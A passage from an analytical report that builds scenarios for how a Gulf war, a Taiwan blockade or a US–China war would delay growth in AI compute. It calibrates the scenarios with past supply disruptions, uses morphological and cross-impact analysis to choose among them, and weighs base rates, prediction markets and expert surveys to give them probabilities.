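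Smuggling is one way around the controls. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He also said the company had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

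Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Smuggling and renting both make official chip sales a poor measure of Chinese developers' compute. An analyst who counts only legal sales to China will overstate the shortage and underestimate how much compute models need.

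Distillation causes a different problem, because it can keep the lag short even when the follower has far fewer chips. Developers who distil a model train their own on answers from a more capable one, so they gain some of the benefit of their rival's compute, and each new American model provides better answers to learn from. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Distillation would help much less after a closure of Taiwan, when the leading developers would also be short of chips and would produce fewer new models to copy.

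The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 gives some idea of how much distillation matters. The Chinese company had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The same person expected new chip restrictions to push the release into early 2027 or later.

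Those restrictions took effect on 19 November. They require licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier limits on exports to China did not cover these chips because they never enter the country. The new rule can explain little of the delay that Z.AI had already built up by then, although overseas suppliers may have become more cautious before it took effect.

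The Business Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's rate of progress would halve. After a year it would be six months behind its old schedule, and if its American rivals kept their pace, a three-month lag would become nine months.

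This agrees with the proportional rule if the loss also halves the growth of Moonshot's compute, but the report doesn't give that figure. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of overseas access, while the rule allows licences. If Moonshot makes each release a bigger improvement, which it could, a longer gap between releases would exaggerate the slowdown. Analysts can test the forecast in late 2027 by comparing it with Moonshot's actual releases and with how much overseas compute the company kept.

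Chinese developers may also offset some of the loss with more efficient designs. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests support this, a scenario that holds efficiency fixed would overstate the delay.

The chips that Chinese companies lose remain available to other customers. Asian data centres were already approaching American customers in November to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% in under four weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, The Business Times reported. A drop over such a short period could have other causes, but it is consistent with restricted chips going to new users. The controls are therefore better evidence of how losing chips affects one country's developers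 than of the effects of a worldwide shortage, in which everybody would have fewer chips.

### Disk drives after the 2011 floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped factories that made a large share of the world's hard disk drives. The makers reported quarterly shipments, so the drop in shipments can be compared with the length of the shutdown.

Western Digital made about 60% of its drives in Thailand. It shipped 57.8 million drives in the quarter before the floods, 28.5 million in the next quarter and 44.2 million in the one after. If shipments would otherwise have stayed level, it lost about 43 million drives over the two quarters, or nearly ten weeks of normal output.

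Its flooded factory restarted after about seven weeks. A simple estimate from the length of the shutdown gives a much smaller loss:

loss from the shutdown alone = 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 weeks of output

To match the actual loss, the restart time R has to satisfy

0.6 × (7 + R) = 9.6, so R ≈ 9 weeks

The slow return to full production therefore caused a larger loss than the shutdown. The true loss was probably even larger, because Western Digital bought Hitachi's disk-drive business in March 2012 and included some of that business's shipments in its second-quarter figure. A chip scenario that ends the loss on the day a factory reopens would understate it, as the simple estimate did.

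The floods also affected companies whose own factories stayed dry. Seagate's shipments fell from about 51 million to 47 million drives because its suppliers' factories had flooded. An AI chip designer could have the same problem if the plant that packaged its chips survived a war but the factory that made its memory did not.

The disk drive industry's recovery is a poor guide to how long rebuilding chip factories would take, though. Drive makers could clean or replace much of their equipment within months, whereas building an advanced chip factory takes years. Demand for personal computers was also weakening by 2012, so the floods weren't necessarily why drive shipments stayed below their old level.

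### Restart times from the 2020–22 chip shortage

Two shutdowns during the 2020–22 chip shortage show how long chip factories can take to recover. On 16 February 2021, Samsung shut its factory in Austin, Texas, after a winter storm led the city to cut its power. Production was close to normal by the end of March, about six weeks later. On 19 March, a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Naka, Japan. Renesas, a major supplier of chips for cars, restarted production after about a month and regained full capacity on 24 June, 14 weeks after the fire.

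Samsung's recovery counts against Pat Gelsinger's warning that a chip factory can't resume production for 90 days after a blackout. But Samsung had some notice of the power cut, so it could shut down in a more orderly way. A sudden blackout might do more damage.

The restart time makes a large difference to the blockade example in the chip section, which assumed a 26-week halt, a 13-week restart and four weeks of stocks. With Samsung's six weeks instead of 13, the share of a year's AI chips lost would fall from 61% to

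0.9 × (26 + 6 − 4) ÷ 52 = 48%

Thirteen weeks is still a sensible central assumption for Taiwan, and six weeks is better as an optimistic case. Samsung and Renesas each had to restart only one factory while suppliers elsewhere kept working, but after a blockade, dozens of Taiwanese factories would need the same engineers, chemicals and spare parts at once.

Customers waited far longer than these factories took to recover. The average time between ordering a chip and receiving it roughly doubled, reaching about 27 weeks in spring 2022, according to the financial firm Susquehanna. The main cause was a surge in demand rather than the accidents. Carmakers suffered especially because they had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers had given their places in the queue to other customers.

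AI chip designers would probably start from a stronger position, since they are among the chipmakers' most profitable customers. But long delivery times encourage buyers to order more than they need. A shortage will therefore end sooner than it would if every order were real demand, though it will still last longer than the factory repairs.

### What each case can calibrate

| Case | Can help calibrate | Can't calibrate |
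|---|---|---|
| Gulf war, 2026 | How well chipmakers and hyperscalers withstand expensive gas; how long badly damaged data centres stay closed | A halt to Taiwanese production; cancelled projects that would have opened in 2028; the loss of Gulf investment, until payment figures appear |
| Chip controls on China, since 2022 | How developers adapt to scarce chips; how far leaks and distillation weaken a restriction | The delay from a worldwide shortage, or from controls that nobody can evade |
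| Thai floods, 2011 | Output lost after a factory reopens; the spread of a shortage through shared suppliers | The time needed to rebuild an advanced chip factory |
| Chip shortage, 2020–22 | Restart times of 6 to 14 weeks for a single factory; the effect of losing a place in the queue | The restart of a whole country's chip industry after a blockade or war |

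## Combine the parts into a small set of scenarios

Past disruptions provide numbers for single links in the chain, such as a restart time or a cancellation rate. A scenario takes one value for each link, but many combinations make no sense. For example, a scenario can't combine a war that never reaches Taiwan with the wartime destruction of Taiwan's chip factories. To find the combinations worth calculating, analysts use morphological analysis to remove those whose parts contradict each other and cross-impact balance to keep those whose parts support each other.

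### From 36 combinations to 11

Morphological analysis starts with a few factors and lists the states each could take. Three factors are enough to begin with here:

- Conflict: the Gulf war continues at its late-2026 level; the Gulf war widens; China quarantines or blockades Taiwan without striking the island; or the United States and China go to war.
- Energy in East Asia: fuel costs about as much as in October 2026; fuel costs far more but is still on sale; or governments ration electricity.
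- Chip supply: chips flow; supply stops but the factories survive; or attacks destroy the factories.

Four conflict states, three energy states and three supply states give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The analyst then removes the contradictory ones. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes three kinds of contradiction. Logical contradictions follow from the definitions. Empirical ones are combinations that are very unlikely based on experience. Normative ones are combinations the analyst chooses to exclude, and Ritchey wants analysts to label these clearly.

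In this table, each row counts only the combinations that the rows above it left standing.

| Contradiction | Reason | Combinations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed factories without a US–China war | Logical: the other conflict states include no strikes on Taiwan | 9 |
| A US–China war without rationing | Empirical: in every CSIS game with a wider war, Taiwan's electricity fell to 24% of normal or less | 6 |
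| A US–China war with chips flowing | Empirical: chip factories get almost no power at that level | 1 |
| A Gulf war that stops chips while fuel is on sale | Empirical: chipmakers coped with the loss of Qatari helium | 4 |
| Rationing with the Gulf war at its present level | Empirical: Taiwan found gas elsewhere | 2 |
| A wider Gulf war, or a quarantine or blockade of Taiwan, with fuel at October prices | Empirical: each would remove fuel or make it riskier to ship | 3 |

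Eleven combinations remain. The empirical exclusions need regular review, because a very cold winter with low fuel stocks could bring rationing even if the Gulf war got no worse.

Ritchey finds that the method typically removes 90% or even 99% of combinations, compared with 69% here. He is describing much larger sets, where comparing pairs of states saves time. Seven factors with six states each give 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs. Here there are 36 combinations and 33 pairs, so reading through every combination is just as easy.

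Reading the whole list is also safer, because comparing pairs can miss a contradiction among three states. For example, a wider Gulf war can stop chip supply through rationing, or it can leave fuel expensive but on sale. Chip supply can also stop while fuel is on sale if China quarantines Taiwan. Each pair is possible, but there is no obvious way for a wider Gulf war to stop chip supply while fuel is on sale.

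### Scoring how states support each other

Morphological analysis rules out only combinations of states that cannot coexist. It therefore keeps a scenario with a wider Gulf war, rationed electricity and an uninterrupted chip supply, even though rationing would tend to stop the chip factories. Cross-impact balance analysis takes account of such pressures. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes how experts score the effect of each state on every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores can also come from published research or estimates based on experience, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*.

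To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each chosen state receives from the other chosen states. The combination is consistent if, for every factor,

total score of the chosen state ≥ total score of each alternative state

This smaller matrix leaves out a US–China war and destroyed factories, so it has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The scores are illustrative. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

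| | Power on sale | Power rationed | Chips flow | Chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Gulf war | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Wider Gulf war | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Taiwan blockade | −3 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| Power on sale | | | +2 | −2 |
| Power rationed | | | −2 | +2 |
| Chips flow | −1 | +1 | | |
| Chips stop | +1 | −1 | | |

In both Gulf war scenarios, chip supply is slightly more likely to continue because Taiwan's ports and airports stay open. If it does continue, rationing becomes slightly more likely because working chip factories use a lot of electricity.

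The combination of a wider Gulf war, rationed power and flowing chips fails because flowing chips score 1 − 2 = −1, below the +1 for stopped chips. Rationing passes, scoring 2 + 1 = 3 against −3 for power on sale. Only three of the 12 combinations pass: the present Gulf war with power on sale and flowing chips, the wider Gulf war with rationing and stopped chips, and the blockade with rationing and stopped chips. The matrix has no columns for the conflict, so it treats the conflict as an outside cause.

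Other published examples also have few consistent combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's example, about five people who influence each other's opinions, 2 of 243 combinations are consistent. In *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) used an invented matrix for trade, security and the economy, in which 4 of 36 combinations are consistent. When they allowed for disturbances of up to three points, the four scenarios merged into two, one with nationalist trade and a stagnant economy and one with freer trade and moderate growth.

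The same concern applies to the matrix above. In the wider Gulf war, a halt in chip supply outscores continued supply by only 2 points, so a small change in one score could reverse the result. In the blockade, the margin is 8 points.

Weimer-Jehle also describes how to see where an inconsistent combination leads: the analyst changes each failing state to the one with the highest score and repeats the test. If the starting combination is a blockade with power still available to buy and chips still being supplied, power is rationed first and the chip supply stops one step later. The CSIS games followed the same order, with gas running out weeks before chip production ended.

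However, these steps have no dates, and the starting point is a fair description of a real blockade's first weeks even though it fails the test. An analyst therefore shouldn't use cross-impact balance to reject a short quarantine, which may end before the economy settles into a new state. Ross and Ross (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. They had an AI model play a panel of experts on Germany's energy transition, then randomly changed the scores to see how often each scenario stayed consistent. They warn that a consistent combination may still not make a coherent story, and that the method doesn't model sudden breaks in how a system works.

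### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis for its AI futures. It narrowed 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre removed contradictory pairs and triplets, sorted the rest into about ten typical futures and revised them with advice from 20 outside experts. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each. For its original set, GO-Science cut 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

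The Centre also removed combinations that it considered less useful to policymakers. For example, it left out a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, but said the reason was not that this future was unlikely. This is a normative exclusion in Ritchey's sense. It keeps the set short, but readers can't infer from the remaining scenarios that open models usually lead to misuse.

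Another exclusion assumes, without saying so, that the leading developer is American. The Centre ruled out a world with no international AI agreement in which one developer leads all others by at least a year while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions conflict if the leader is American, but a Chinese developer with a year's lead would satisfy both.

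The biggest difference is in the choice of inputs. The Centre left out a global economic crisis and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply because it judged that they act mainly through other factors. That suits a study of AI's general direction, but a study of conflict has to start with them. The Centre's "Hot War" ending includes an invasion of Taiwan, which slows the growth of training compute below its previous trend. The delays calculated below could help quantify that slowdown.

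### Five scenarios

Five of the 11 combinations differ enough to need separate calculations. The others are close variants. For example, a US–China war that leaves the factories intact reduces compute by about as much as a blockade of the same length.

The figures in the next table are illustrative. They are based on the earlier baseline, in which a stock of 100 units doubles every year, with the shock beginning at the start of year 1. The ranges in brackets come from varying the assumptions described below the table.

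| Scenario | New chips or capacity lost | Recovery rule | Compute delay after year 1, in months | After year 2 | Model delay, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Gulf war, chips flowing | 3% a year for two years | None until the war ends | 0.3 | 0.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Wider Gulf war with rationing | 19% of one year (0–38%) | Back to the old schedule | 1.7 (0–3.6) | 0.8 (0–1.7) | 0–4 |
| Short quarantine of Taiwan | None, but some chips arrive late (0–16% lost) | Back to the old schedule | 0 (0–1.4) | 0 (0–0.7) | 0–1.4 |
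| Year-long blockade | 90% of one year, then 22% of the next | Back to the old schedule after a 13-week restart | 10.3 | 7.1 (4.4–10.3) | 5–10 |
| US–China war that destroys plants | 90% every year until rebuilding | Surviving plants expand as planned | 10.3 | 19.5 | 13–27 by year 3 |

In the blockade and war scenarios, the estimated delay to models ranges from half the compute delay to all of it. The lower end assumes that AI systems doing research keep much of their pace without new chips. In the milder scenarios, the range mostly reflects uncertainty about how many chips are lost. All the scenarios assume that developers keep the same share of chips for research.

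**The long Gulf war.** The Strait of Hormuz stays closed to normal traffic for two more years, but Taiwan and South Korea keep buying fuel elsewhere. Developers cancel some sites in Europe and Asia, and American sites lack the electricity to replace them, so the world loses 3% of its new capacity each year.

Oil and gas need separate assumptions in this scenario. *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz* (Sassi, 2026) reports that oil flows through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 77% and LNG traffic by 92% between late 2025 and mid-2026. Oil has recovered further since then. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that crude exports in early October were about 40% below their pre-war level, although the number of tankers visible to satellite tracking was down 99%. Many ships sail with their transponders off, so counting only visible tankers overstates the loss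 of oil.

Forecasts that assumed the Strait of Hormuz would reopen quickly are no longer usable. gCaptain's *Hormuz Disruption to Stall 2026 LNG Trade, Demand to Rise by 2050* (2026) reported Shell's statement in June that world LNG trade could stay flat in 2026 if flows returned to normal within three months, but LNG shipments through the strait had stopped completely by late August. gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026) reported that the energy trader Vitol expects buyers to keep paying extra for the risk of lost supply. Some cancelled sites might therefore stay cancelled after a peace deal.

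**The wider Gulf war.** More fighting in the Gulf can't remove much more LNG, because almost none is getting out. This scenario therefore needs a second failure. One possibility is that other exporters hold back gas or coal for their own use, as China did with helium in July. Suppose Taiwan and South Korea then ration electricity for 13 weeks and close half of their chip factories, which take another 13 weeks to restart. With four weeks of stocks abroad, the world loses

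0.45 × (13 + 13 − 4) ÷ 52 = 19%

of a year's AI chips. Here 0.45 is half of Taiwan's 90% share. Losing half of South Korea's memory at the same time adds little, because chips need both parts.

If the governments rotate blackouts instead, so that every factory stops, the loss doubles to 38%. The loss falls to zero if chip factories keep all their power.

In the **short quarantine** scenario, China's coast guard diverts cargo ships bound for Taiwan for eight weeks, and airlines stop carrying freight to and from the island. Most fuel tankers still get through, so the factories keep working and finished chips pile up. Buyers abroad have four weeks of stock, so deliveries to data centres are about four weeks late when the quarantine ends. The delay then disappears as airlines clear the backlog.

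This mild result could change quickly. If China also turned back the fuel tankers, Taiwan's coal would keep its power stations running for about 58 days, only two days longer than the quarantine. A single blackout that stopped every factory for 13 weeks would reduce the year's supply of chips by 16%, after allowing for stocks, and leave compute 1.4 months behind at the end of the year.

**The year-long blockade.** No chips leave Taiwan for a year, and nobody replaces them. The stock therefore grows from 100 to 110 instead of 200:

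12 × log₂(200 ÷ 110) = 10.3 months

If additions return to schedule immediately, the stock reaches 310 a year later instead of 400, and the delay falls to 4.4 months. This is too optimistic because the factories first have to restart. Losing another 13 weeks of Taiwanese output reduces the second year's additions from 200 to 155 and leaves a delay of 7.1 months. If growth resumes from the lower base instead, the delay stays at 10.3 months.

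Four weeks of stocks abroad would cut the first-year delay to 9.3 months. The factories would also keep making chips for about eight weeks, until the coal ran out. If those chips shipped when the blockade ended, the second-year delay would fall from 7.1 months to about 6.2.

Most models due in the first nine months could still arrive on time, but developers would struggle to protect research for longer than that. At the end of the first year, a developer that had planned to split its compute equally between research and users would need 91% of its available compute to keep research on schedule. Users would then get a tenth of the compute planned for them.

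In the **US–China war** scenario, attacks destroy Taiwan's chip factories and packaging plants, and the surviving plants supply 10% of the chips planned for each year. The stock of compute reaches 110 units after one year, 130 after two and 170 after three, when the baseline reaches 800. Compute is then 26.8 months behind the baseline, and the shortfall is too large for developers to protect research by cutting off users.

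The lower end of the range for models, 13 months, is probably optimistic because it assumes that AI researchers can keep making progress for three years with hardly any new chips for experiments. If the war started after new plants in Arizona and elsewhere had reduced Taiwan's share of working AI chips to 60%, the compute delay after three years would be 12.9 months.

### When power is also short

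The table assumes that every chip has a powered site. Suppose instead that sites can run only 150 units at the end of the first year. Usable compute in the baseline is then 150 units, even though developers own 200 units of chips. A break in chip supply that cuts chips by 30%, from 200 units to 140, would cut usable compute by only 7%, from 150 to 140.

The power limit affects the five scenarios very differently:

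| Scenario | Usable compute after year 1 | Loss against 150 | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Gulf war | 148.5 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Wider Gulf war | 150 | None | None |
| Short quarantine | 150 | None | None |
| Year-long blockade | 110 | 27% | 9.2 |
| US–China war | 110 | 27% | 9.2 |

Rationing in East Asia causes no delay in this case, because even the worst version leaves 162 units of chips for 150 units of power. This assumes that the data centres are in countries with enough electricity. The long Gulf war still causes a small delay because it removes powered sites, which are already the scarcer input.

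The blockade causes about the same delay with the power limit as without it, but a much smaller percentage loss. A build-out limited by power grows 50% in the year instead of doubling, so the baseline would have passed 110 units 2.8 months into the year.

A power shortage can also hide a chip shortage for a while. After the earlier 60% break, developers would own 340 units of chips at the end of the second year instead of 400. If their sites had power for only 300, the missing chips would not reduce usable compute. If new power plants then raised that limit to 400, usable compute would be 15% below plan, and a 2.8-month delay would appear two years after the break began.

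### Feedbacks that could reverse a result

Each scenario so far describes how the conflict changes the supply of compute but leaves out how governments, investors and rival states would respond. Some of their responses are large enough to change the result.

If the government guaranteed power to chip factories, it could remove the whole delay in the wider Gulf war scenario. In the cross-impact matrix, this guarantee changes the effect of rationing on chip supply from −2 to 0. Continued chip supply then scores +1 and a halt scores −1, so production survives. The guarantee doesn't save production in a long blockade, where continued supply still scores −2 because Taiwan would eventually run out of fuel.

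Wartime spending on AI can't buy chips that nobody is making. If only 10 units are available during a blockade, a government that doubles its budget mostly raises their price. It could still direct those chips to a favoured developer, which might then release its models on schedule despite delays at all the other developers.

Emergency powers could do more where sites are the limit. Suppose the government speeds up permits and grid connections during the wider Gulf war, and sites can run 180 units instead of 150. About 181 units of chips are available even after the rationing, so usable compute ends the year 20% above the baseline. In that case the war would speed up the build-out rather than slow it, though local opposition and the shortage of turbines make such a quick increase doubtful.

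A market crash could make the long Gulf war much more damaging. If AI spending stays flat for a year, developers add about a third less compute than planned, and the total stock of compute reaches 167 units. The delay is then 3.1 months instead of 0.3, longer than in the central case of rationing.

In a blockade, the crash would matter mainly during the recovery. Investors who refuse to pay for 33 of the planned 100 units make no difference when only 10 are available, so adding the two losses would double-count. But lenders might also stop financing new sites. If sites could run only 200 units at the end of the second year, 65 of the 265 units of chips available by then would sit unused, and the delay would be 12 months instead of 7.1.

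AI progress itself could cause a conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state pursuing a decisive lead in AI could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". They expect sabotage to range from cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that if China feared falling behind in AI, its likely last resort would be a move to control Taiwan's chip production.

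This feedback matters most for the long Gulf war, the scenario that otherwise looks safest, in which American developers keep getting chips and their models keep improving. The analyst could add a column for each conflict state and score flowing chips +1 for a blockade of Taiwan and −1 for the present Gulf war. The combination of the present Gulf war and flowing chips would then fail the consistency test, because steady AI progress pushes China towards a blockade.

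The matrix exaggerates this effect because it includes nothing else that influences China's decision. A full version would need scores for deterrence, Chinese politics and the cost of a war, any of which could outweigh one point. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since Hendrycks and his co-authors think that mutual threats of sabotage could keep the peace by making each state hesitate to seek a lead that might provoke its rivals to attack. Until there is better evidence, an analyst could leave this score at zero in the main calculation and report the results at +1 and −1 separately.

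## Give the scenarios probabilities

The delays calculated so far range from almost nothing in a long Gulf war to more than two years after a US–China war. A developer deciding whether to buy a reserve of chips also needs to know how likely each scenario is, but scenario writers have long disagreed about whether to give probabilities.

### The dispute over probabilities

The case against probabilities comes largely from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning team at Shell described futures in which oil producers forced up prices, and this helped prepare managers for the 1973 oil shock. Wack wanted to change what managers took for granted, and a low probability would have given them an excuse to ignore an uncomfortable scenario. Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario work, advised against probabilities because readers tend to take only the most likely scenario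 seriously.

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) belongs to this tradition. It says the future is impossible to predict and urges readers to prepare for many possible futures, but it also gives numbers from a survey of what experts expect.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued the opposite in 2001, about the IPCC's emissions scenarios. He warned that if the experts didn't give probabilities, users who knew less would invent their own. A reader given five scenarios without probabilities may well assume that each has a one-in-five chance.

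In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write the scenarios, and forecasters then answer clusters of short-term questions that would show which scenario is approaching. For a blockade, one question might be whether China will announce customs inspections of Taiwan-bound ships by June. Forecasters can check their forecasts within months and learn from their mistakes.

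Their approach suits these scenarios, because nobody can judge whether a chip reserve is worth its price without some idea of how likely each scenario is. Schwartz's worry is still a good reason to finish the scenarios before assigning probabilities, so that an unlikely war is worked out as carefully as a likely one.

### Turning a level into a dated question

A question needs a deadline, a threshold and a source that will settle it. For the Gulf, an analyst could ask, "Will traffic through Hormuz average at least 80% of its pre-war level for 30 days in a row before 1 April 2027, counting ships that sail with their transponders off?" If the count left out those ships, the answer could be "no" even though most of the oil was moving again.

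A prediction market's rules can exclude the event that matters. Accrue's *Will China blockade Taiwan by June 30* reproduces the rules of a contract on Polymarket, a betting site where a share pays $1 if the event happens, so the share's price can be read as a probability. Drills, sanctions and customs delays don't count as a blockade. Neither do incidents confined to small islands, or shipowners' own decisions to stay away when China isn't enforcing a closure. But the shipping experts CSIS interviewed expected commercial lines to obey a notice alone, so Taiwan's ports could empty without the contract paying out.

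A prediction market's price also partly reflects how traders expect the contract's rules to be interpreted. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran, which also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that wording might include even a brief interruption. Kalshi has a staff member decide such cases, while its rival Polymarket uses a far more elaborate process.

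### Start with base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable periods. China has not attempted a full-scale invasion of Taiwan in the 77 years since 1949. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into an estimate. After n years without an event,

chance of at least one in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

For 2027 to 2029 this gives 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7%. The figure is probably too low, because the rule gives 1960 as much weight as 2026, and China now has the world's largest navy.

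In the Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz has been closed to normal traffic for roughly 37 of the war's 40 weeks and has reopened once. At one reopening per 37 weeks of closure, the chance of another in the next 13 weeks is

1 − e^(−13/37) ≈ 30%

A different method uses only the length of the current closure, about 21 weeks. If today is a random moment in that closure, the chance that it lasts at least another 13 weeks is 21 ÷ (21 + 13), or 62%, and the chance of a reopening within that time is 38%.

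One past reopening is very little evidence, so the 95% interval around the 30% estimate runs from about 1% to 86%. Still, both methods put the probability below 50%, whereas the IMF's central forecast assumes that shipments resume by March.

Betting markets on the Gulf war don't help much in setting these probabilities. Francis (2026), in *US Iran Polymarket Odds*, reported in October that one trader had staked $16,000 on an American invasion of Iran. That contract could resolve to "no" after months of air strikes with the strait still shut, so its price is a poor guide to gas supplies.

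### The odds for Taiwan

Forecasters have answered several dated questions about Taiwan. Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' forecasts, hosts *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is a play-money market that resolves according to Metaculus's ruling.

| Exact wording | Site and date | Probability |
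|---|---|---|
| "Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?" (2028) | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% |
| "Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?" | Manifold, undated | 32% |
| "Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?" | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% (2030), 70% (2035) |

The 2028 deadline appears to mean the start of that year, since Metaculus had already settled the 2025 part by November 2025. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a Manifold figure of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two, although they answer nearly the same question.

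An analyst who used only the invasion questions would leave out a blockade, which the forecasters considered more likely. But the analyst can't just add the two probabilities, because an invasion would probably include a blockade. The chance of at least one before 2030 would be 40% if every invasion included a blockade and 72% if the two never occurred together. The blockade figure also deserves less trust, because it comes from 90 forecasters, compared with 886 for the Metaculus invasion question.

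Bloomberg Economics gives a total blockade a "low probability" over five years but no number, so it is unclear whether this contradicts the 40%. In the 1950s, the CIA's Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they all approved an estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Metaculus odds in the table also predate a change of view in Washington. American officials now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They think that an anti-corruption purge has delayed China's military preparations and that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the ruling party wins a fourth term, they expect the danger to grow from 2028. An analyst should therefore move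 some probability from 2027 to later years instead of spreading it evenly.

Officials' warnings that give a timeframe have a mixed record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* notes that Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 that an invasion of Taiwan could come within two years, and gave the same two-year timeframe again in 2023.

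Crowds of forecasters have had some success. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Metaculus forecast put the chance of an invasion at 65%, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*. That forecast was weighted towards people with the best records. The unweighted median was closer, at 79%, but we can't tell from one war which method is better.

Market prices may also move because a bettor has secret information. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large bets on unlikely military events won 52% of the time on Polymarket, and suggests that classified leaks may be the reason. If so, prices were far too low before those bets, and a sudden large bet on a blockade would be worth investigating.

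A defensible probability range for an invasion before 2030 runs from 4%, the base rate, to 32%, Manifold's figure. A blockade needs its own range, and 10% to 40% would cover both Metaculus's figure and a reasonable reading of Bloomberg's "low".

### What expert surveys measure

Surveys of specialists often report the share who hold a view, which is easy to mistake for a probability. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that 70% of the nearly 450 experts the Atlantic Council surveyed believe China will try to take Taiwan by force by 2036, up from 50% two years earlier. If those 70% each put the chance at 60% and everyone else put it at 10%, the average probability would be 45%.

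Other surveys measure only whether experts think a risk has risen or fallen. For *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) polled 79 American specialists in December 2025. 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, and 24% thought it was lower. A specialist whose estimate rose from 1% to 2% would give the same answer as one whose estimate rose from 20% to 40%. Only 13% thought the military purges would keep China from using significant force within two years, so the officials' confidence about 2027 wasn't widely shared at the time.

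In the most useful survey for scenario work, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) asked 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts about the next five years, with questions conditional on China's goals. If China wanted to force immediate unification, about 80% considered a blockade with heavy use of force likely. If it wanted only to punish Taiwan, 71% of the Taiwanese experts expected a quarantine of the main island, while a slim majority of the Americans did not.

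To get an overall probability from such answers, the analyst also needs the chance of each goal:

P(blockade) = P(force unification) × P(blockade if so) + P(punish) × P(blockade if so)

Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing has a 5% chance of trying to force unification and a 30% chance of setting out to punish Taiwan. If a blockade follows in 80% of the first case and 20% of the second, the overall probability of a blockade is 4% + 6% = 10%. More than half of the risk comes from the milder goal because it is six times as likely.

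### Asking about AI given the event

Defense Priorities' *Expert Survey* asks how likely a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is within five years, then how likely China would be to strike American bases in Japan if it invaded. An analyst can extend this chain of questions to AI: "If China blockades Taiwan before 2028, will the total stock of AI chips at the end of 2028 be at least twice the stock at the end of 2026?" Forecasters should also answer the question for a world without a blockade.

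The difference between the two answers reflects more than the effect of the blockade. If rapid AI progress makes China more likely to act, blockades will tend to occur in worlds where AI was already ahead of schedule, and the comparison will understate the delay. Asking forecasters to assume, for both answers, the same level of AI progress on the day before the blockade removes much of this problem.

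### Why detailed stories seem too likely

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability, but people often find the more detailed story more convincing, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

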